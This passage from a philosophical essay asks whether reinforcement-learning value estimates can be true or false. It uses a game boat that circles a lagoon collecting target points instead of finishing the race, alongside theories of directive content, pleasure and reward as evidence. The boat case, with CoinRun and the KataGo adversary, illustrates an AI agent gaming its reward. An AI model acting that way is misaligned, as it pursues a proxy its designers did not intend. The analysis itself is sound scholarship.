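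### Judging by reward instead of truth

Rusanen and colleagues call value estimates goal-directed representations, whose role is to find opportunities for successful action. They contrast them with states that detect things in the environment, such as the frog's response to small dark moving dots. On their view, we should judge goal-directed representations by how well they help the agent gain reward, so they would not ask whether the 0.9 is true.

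Their argument rests on the fact that reward depends on the agent. Sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey but not for a cat, and it is more rewarding when the monkey is hungry. No physical property of sugar determines how rewarding it is. Two agents in the same world can have different reward functions (the rules that determine how much reward each situation brings), and neither function is more accurate than the other. A reward, such as the points a game gives for a target, also doesn't represent anything accurately or inaccurately.

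Value estimates can be wrong even if all of this is true of reward. The designers choose the reward, which is neither true nor false, but once the reward, the policy and the environment are fixed, the expected return is a definite number that an estimate can match or miss. Imagine a second boat that circles the same lagoon but receives 1 for winning the race and 0 for everything else. The true value of the lagoon is 0 for that boat, so an estimate of 0.9 is correct in the first boat and wrong in the second. The accuracy of an estimate is therefore a matter of fact, even though it depends on the agent's reward function.

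Reward alone is also a poor measure of a critic because an agent can choose well with wrong estimates or do badly with accurate ones, as in the lever task. The critic's learning rule isn't designed to maximize reward either. An agent with estimates of 9 for the lagoon and 7.5 for the course, both ten times too high, would still choose the lagoon. Training would bring the 9 down towards 0.9, even though the correction wouldn't increase the agent's reward.

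Rusanen and colleagues may be making the weaker claim that a value estimate doesn't have to picture the physical world. They define value as the expected long-term reward, and they remark that an agent can act optimally by looking one step ahead if it assumes that its estimates perfectly reflect the environment, although in practice the estimates are uncertain. It is hard to see what an estimate could be uncertain about if there were nothing for it to match. On this reading, their account is consistent with calling the 0.9 accurate. Their reward standard then measures a critic's usefulness, not its accuracy. The two can differ, since the compatible critic gave the exact policy gradient even though every value was wrong.

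### When a state counts as an instruction

The 0.9 might instead be a directive, such as "go to the lagoon". Ward asks what a state has to do in a system to count as a directive representation. This is a version of what the philosopher William Ramsey calls the Job Description Challenge, which is to say what role a state must play to be a representation. Ramsey argues that reliably detecting something is not enough. The immune system reliably reacts to infections, but we wouldn't say its job is to represent them.

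Ward points out that directive states face the same problem. The heart's contractions reliably send oxygen around the body, but they aren't an instruction to the blood to deliver it. A nerve cell in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract without representing the command "contract". Ward calls such states triggers.

On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. For example, someone's intention to get the last ingredient for dinner might lead them to the shop, a neighbour's door or the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash they have. Citing the intention explains how they would get the ingredient in all these circumstances. If a state always produces the same behaviour, citing its content adds nothing to a plain causal explanation.

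"Specific" means, roughly, that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. Parts of the brain that keep us balanced contribute to throwing a ball, but they don't represent "throw the ball", because they contribute in the same general way to many other actions. The alternative behaviours need only be possible, so a brain state that has always produced a grasp with the same finger movements still qualifies if it would produce the grasp with other movements after the loss of a finger.

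Several philosophers link directive content to behaviour in the opposite way, holding that a signal is more like an instruction the more tightly it is tied to a single action. Ward replies that they assume the signal is already a representation and ask only which kind it is. If a tight link to action were enough to make something a representation, every heartbeat would count as an instruction.

Whether a critic's output passes Ward's test depends on how the agent uses it. A boat that planned ahead as AlphaGo does would steer toward the lagoon whether it lay to the left or the right, and would go around any boat in the way. If a different bay had the high estimate, the boat would go there instead, so this estimate passes the test. When the agent uses the critic only in training, a high estimate for the lagoon strengthens whichever action has just brought the boat there, which may be a left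 turn on one run and a right turn on another. The estimate still promotes one outcome through different actions, but only by changing the actor first. Ward sets no limit on the delay, so this critic may pass too, though less clearly.

A TD error does worse on Ward's test. With a learning rate of 0.5, an error of +0.4 raises a stored estimate by 0.2, and the error can't correct the estimate in any other way. That makes it look like a trigger, which counts against the half of Shea's account on which the error is an instruction to revise. One could object that in a neural network the same error changes thousands of connections, by amounts that vary with the state. Ward considers a similar objection about the heart, which can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. One could reply that behaviours count as different only if the difference matters to what we are explaining, or only if the system that uses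 the signal treats them differently. A network applies one formula in every state, so its updates seem closer to heartbeats than to different ways of getting an ingredient. This doesn't affect the descriptive half of Shea's account, because Ward's test is only for directives.

The preference agent in the lever task also fails if "pull left" is a single command that a program always carries out in the same way. It would pass if it were a robot whose arm controller worked out how to reach the lever from any starting posture and around any obstacle, because the same preference, learned by the same rule, could then produce a pull through many different movements. The boat's actor reaches the lagoon from many places, but it may do so by producing a different steering command in each state, with no single internal state that persists and adjusts the route. It would then circle the lagoon reliably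 without containing an instruction to do so.

A state can pass Ward's test without being correct. If the planning boat's estimate works partly as an instruction to go to the lagoon, the boat follows that instruction by getting there, but we still have to check separately whether 0.9 is the right amount.

### Can a pleasure be mistaken?

Pleasure guides choice and learning in animals somewhat as value estimates do in programs, and philosophers disagree about whether it works as a description or a command. The pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience is called its valence. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) defends evaluativism, the view that valence represents how good or bad something is. More exactly, it represents adaptive value, which is roughly how much a thing helps or harms an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing.

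Carruthers notes that natural selection has made some things pleasant, such as eating when hungry, and others unpleasant, such as injury. Animals also learn to like or dislike things that predict these. Valence thus carries information about adaptive value, which explains why valence is useful in decisions and learning. On theories of content like Shea's, valence therefore represents adaptive value.

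A feeling can also misrepresent value. Carruthers describes someone who eats a chicken salad, wakes up vomiting, and can't bear the thought of chicken for weeks. If a virus caused the sickness, the disgust falsely represents harmless food as bad, just as a critic's low estimate for a good state is false. *Pleasure and Desire* extends this to desires, which Carruthers thinks contain pleasure as a part. He in effect compares a desire to the detective's list in Anscombe's example, since a desire represents the value of an option correctly or incorrectly. Most philosophers would compare it to the shopper's list, but in his view only intentions and urges to move are like that list.

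Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, defend the opposing view, imperativism. They hold that a pleasant experience is pleasant because it commands "More of me!" and an unpleasant one is unpleasant because it commands "Less of me!", where "me" is the experience itself, not the chicken or the injury. A command can't be false, so on this view disgust at harmless chicken would be unhelpful but not false.

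Barlassina and Hayward argue that their view explains why unpleasantness motivates us without any further desire. The view also fits how complex animals learn. An animal with an injured ankle tries walking normally, finds it unpleasant, and experiments until it finds a gait that hurts less. Later it may discover that a different sleeping position helps too. The pain isn't there to produce any single movement, so they conclude that the command must be about the pain. Such a command would easily pass Ward's test, because the animal can carry it out in many ways.

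Carruthers replies that even if valence does contain a command, it still carries information about adaptive value, and imperativists have to show that this information can't explain valence's effects without the command. He adds that people often can't help looking at a gruesome accident. A command to have less of that experience should make them look away, while a representation of something bad would attract attention, because bad things are important to know about. He also argues that researchers find signals of positive valence mainly in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, not in the areas that plan movement, where he would expect to find commands. This argument is less secure than he suggests, since Hayden and Niv dispute whether the orbitofrontal cortex represents values at all.

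Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, describes cases where evaluation and pleasantness seem to separate. In one, a general and a saint have both saved a village, and both feel proud as the villagers celebrate them. The general enjoys the pride, but the saint finds it unpleasant, because a servant of God should be humble, even though the pride represents both as good. Carruthers answers that the saint makes two evaluations, a positive one of the deeds and a strongly negative one of the pride. Barlassina anticipated this reply and objects that the saint should then feel both pleasure and displeasure, whereas the saint in the story feels no pleasure. The disagreement depends on what an imaginary person feels, which is weak evidence for either theory.

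For Carruthers, a human player's enjoyment of circling the lagoon represents the trick as adaptively valuable. This is probably false, because circling a lagoon in a computer game doesn't feed or protect anyone. For Barlassina and Hayward, the enjoyment is a command, which the player obeys by circling again. Neither account applies directly to the agent's 0.9. The agent didn't evolve, so nothing literally has adaptive value for it. But if engineers trained thousands of boats and copied only those that won races, winning would play much the same role as survival, and points for targets would be a poor sign of winning.

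### Reward as evidence

In the usual formulation of reinforcement learning, the reward both trains the agent and defines what it is supposed to maximize. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that in people and animals, the signals used for training differ from what they aim to maximize. Training needs simple, innate signals, such as those produced by food or injury. But if people aimed only at these signals, the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them, and people can recognize such behaviour as a problem and resist it. It is also hard to explain what people aim at by appealing to acquired goals, such as their children's welfare, because people seem to acquire new goals by learning, which already requires something to aim at.

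De Font-Reaulx proposes that a reward signal is evidence of a further quantity he calls basic value. He compares this to vision. The brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. Similarly, the pleasure of a meal would help an animal estimate the meal's basic value. A button that produced the signal artificially would be like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know how it works.

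His model adds a hidden parameter θ. (It has nothing to do with the adjustable numbers in an actor, which usually go by the same letter.) It fixes the basic value of each step, written

u_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ. The correct value of a state is the expected long-term total of basic value, not of the observations. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every observation equals the basic value of the step.

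An ideal agent would consider many hypotheses about θ and use Bayes' rule to update their probabilities. Suppose the boat assigns a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that hitting targets is what matters and 0.2 to the hypothesis that winning is what matters. Circling is worth 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, so the boat estimates its value as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72. Evidence for the second hypothesis would lower the estimate even if the boat kept collecting the same points. The estimates converge on the correct values if the agent's hypotheses are adequate and the evidence isn't systematically misleading.

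TD learning can reach the correct values without any of these calculations. The agent simply puts the observation in place of the reward when it calculates the TD error. With the values in a table, and the usual conditions for TD learning met, it is enough that the observation is right on average for each kind of step:

average of o, given s, a and s′ = u_θ(s, a, s′)

A single observation can be far from the basic value and the signal can still satisfy the condition. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 0.6, and the signal is 1 after six meals in ten and 0 after the rest. The estimate still approaches 0.6, just as the lever agent's number approached 0.7.

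De Font-Reaulx's example of failure is an agent for which basic value lies in healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. We can put numbers to it, treating each food as the end of a run:

| Food | Basic value | Sugar signal | Estimate after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentils | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Doughnut | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The estimates do settle, but on the amount of sugar instead of the basic value. The TD errors then average zero, so they don't show that the estimates are wrong, and eating more doughnuts doesn't correct them. The correction has to come from another source, as in De Font-Reaulx's example of a person who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. Some biases are less harmful. A signal that was always twice the basic value would double all the estimates without changing their order.

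The convergence results assume that θ has a true value, but it is not obvious what would determine that value in a real mind. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man, Kurt, who optimizes for holiness. We can explain Kurt's behavior even if holiness doesn't exist, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes value representations accurate. If nothing fixes how holy an act is, Kurt's estimates have no number to converge on. The theory explains how a learner could treat its own rewards as mistaken, but it doesn't yet specify which facts would make the resulting estimates right.

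Whether the boat's estimate of 0.9 is correct depends on whether winning is its basic value. If it is, the points are systematically misleading and the estimate is false. But an ordinary agent learns from points alone and has no hypotheses about what they indicate, so calling winning its basic value only restates what the designers wanted. The boat with two hypotheses, by contrast, can lower its estimate when it learns that points are a bad guide. De Font-Reaulx, writing online as paul dfr, adds that an agent with such doubts would have reason to avoid irreversible actions, in case it later learned it had been pursuing the wrong thing.

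### Which evaluations could be felt

An estimate could be accurate even if the agent felt nothing. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks which states in AI systems could be felt as good or bad if the systems were conscious. He doesn't take sides between evaluativism and imperativism, since their supporters could agree on what a state has to do to be felt as good or bad.

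Butlin considers an input condition and an output condition. The input condition, which he treats as tentative, is that the state tracks how good or bad something is, which involves tracking some descriptive property of it. The output condition is that the state motivates actions that amount to taking a stance towards the thing it evaluates. For example, you stop touching a bruise because it feels bad, seek out a beautiful view again, or back away from a rearing cobra. A state can also meet this condition by changing what the system learns to pursue or avoid later. By contrast, if past conditioning makes you turn left whenever you reach a certain junction, your turn doesn't express an evaluation of the junction. Butlin also tentatively suggests that felt evaluations feed into further processing rather than causing actions directly.

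He applies this to a network that receives rewards only in training. Each reward arrives after the network has produced its action, too late to affect how it processed the input. If any experience the network had would have to arise during that processing, it couldn't have been one that evaluated the input in light of the reward. The argument doesn't cover transformers that take earlier rewards as part of their input and use them to choose later actions, because a reward could contribute to an experience in them.

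AlphaGo's value network is a better candidate. It evaluates possible future positions, much as a person imagines an outcome and finds it attractive, and these evaluations influence the program's moves without any learning or reward signal. Butlin concludes that many evaluative states in AI could qualify, possibly even in systems that aren't learning. He isn't claiming that AlphaGo is conscious.

Deep Q-networks (DQNs) learn a value for each possible action and usually take the action with the highest value. Butlin compares these outputs to feelings of motivation. However, the action values are the end product of the network's evaluation and lead directly to a choice, instead of feeding into further processing. So a DQN's action values may be good estimates of expected return and still be poor candidates for feelings.

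A critic used only in training falls between these cases. It evaluates the present state while the network is processing it, and its estimate changes what the actor learns to pursue, which is one of the effects Butlin allows. But the estimate goes into a fixed update formula, and it is doubtful whether that counts as further cognition. None of this affects whether the estimate is correct. If KataGo's 99% confidence had felt pleasant while the adversary was surrounding its stones, the pleasure would have been based on a false estimate.

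### Four standards for one number

The arguments so far use at least four standards: the reward to expect under the current policy, the reward to expect under the best policy, what the designers wanted, and what is good for the agent. These standards lead to different conclusions about the boat. To apply the designers' standard, we can assign 1 to a win and 0 to anything else, and suppose that the boat would still win six races in ten if it left the lagoon at once.

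| Standard | Correct number for the lagoon | Verdict on 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Points under the current policy | 0.9 | Correct |
| Points under the best policy | 1.0 | Too low by 0.1 |
| Designers' goal, current policy | 0 | Too high by 0.9 |
| Designers' goal, best policy | 0.6 | Too high by 0.3 |
| What is good for the agent | Unknown | None |

The designers' standard needs two rows because the correct value depends on both what the designers wanted and which policy will choose the agent's actions.

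By the second standard, the estimate is slightly too low, because the best policy for collecting points also circles the lagoon but doesn't miss any targets. DeepMind (2020) also says that rewarding the boat for hitting targets in the real game changed the optimal policy to going in circles. The boat's critic therefore differs from the one in CoinRun, whose estimates stayed high at a wall that no longer had a coin beside it. *Reward Function Design* distinguishes between failures where the reward itself favours something the designers didn't want and failures where the learned value function departs from the reward in unfamiliar situations. Only the second kind is an error in the critic's estimate of reward.

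We can't apply the last standard because it is unclear whether anything is good or bad for such an agent. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. But a system can pursue an outcome without benefiting from it. Some people hold that only living things have interests, because they have to maintain themselves. In his talk on valence, Butlin replies that animals also have pleasant and unpleasant experiences about events outside themselves, such as reproduction, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind these experiences. If the boat did enjoy the lagoon, circling might be good for it even if the designers didn't want it to circle, but we would still need a scale for comparing that benefit with 0.9.

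We can find out which standard fits this critic by changing one thing at a time and watching its TD errors. If the actor stops missing targets, the points from each circle rise from 0.09 to 0.1, the errors become positive on average, and the estimate climbs towards 1.0, but only because the current policy has become the best one. A Q-learning agent, whose targets assume the best next action, could approach 1.0 while its behaviour still included deliberate misses. What the designers want can make this critic's estimate wrong only after they have put it into the reward. If they decide that they enjoy watching the boat go round, 0.9 is no longer too high by their standard, but the errors don't change. If they pay someone to watch and take off 0.05 for every circle, the expected return falls to 0.04 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.4. The old estimate is then too high by 0.5, the errors turn negative, and finishing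 the race for 0.75 becomes the better choice. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of such feedback might have kept the real boat out of the lagoon.
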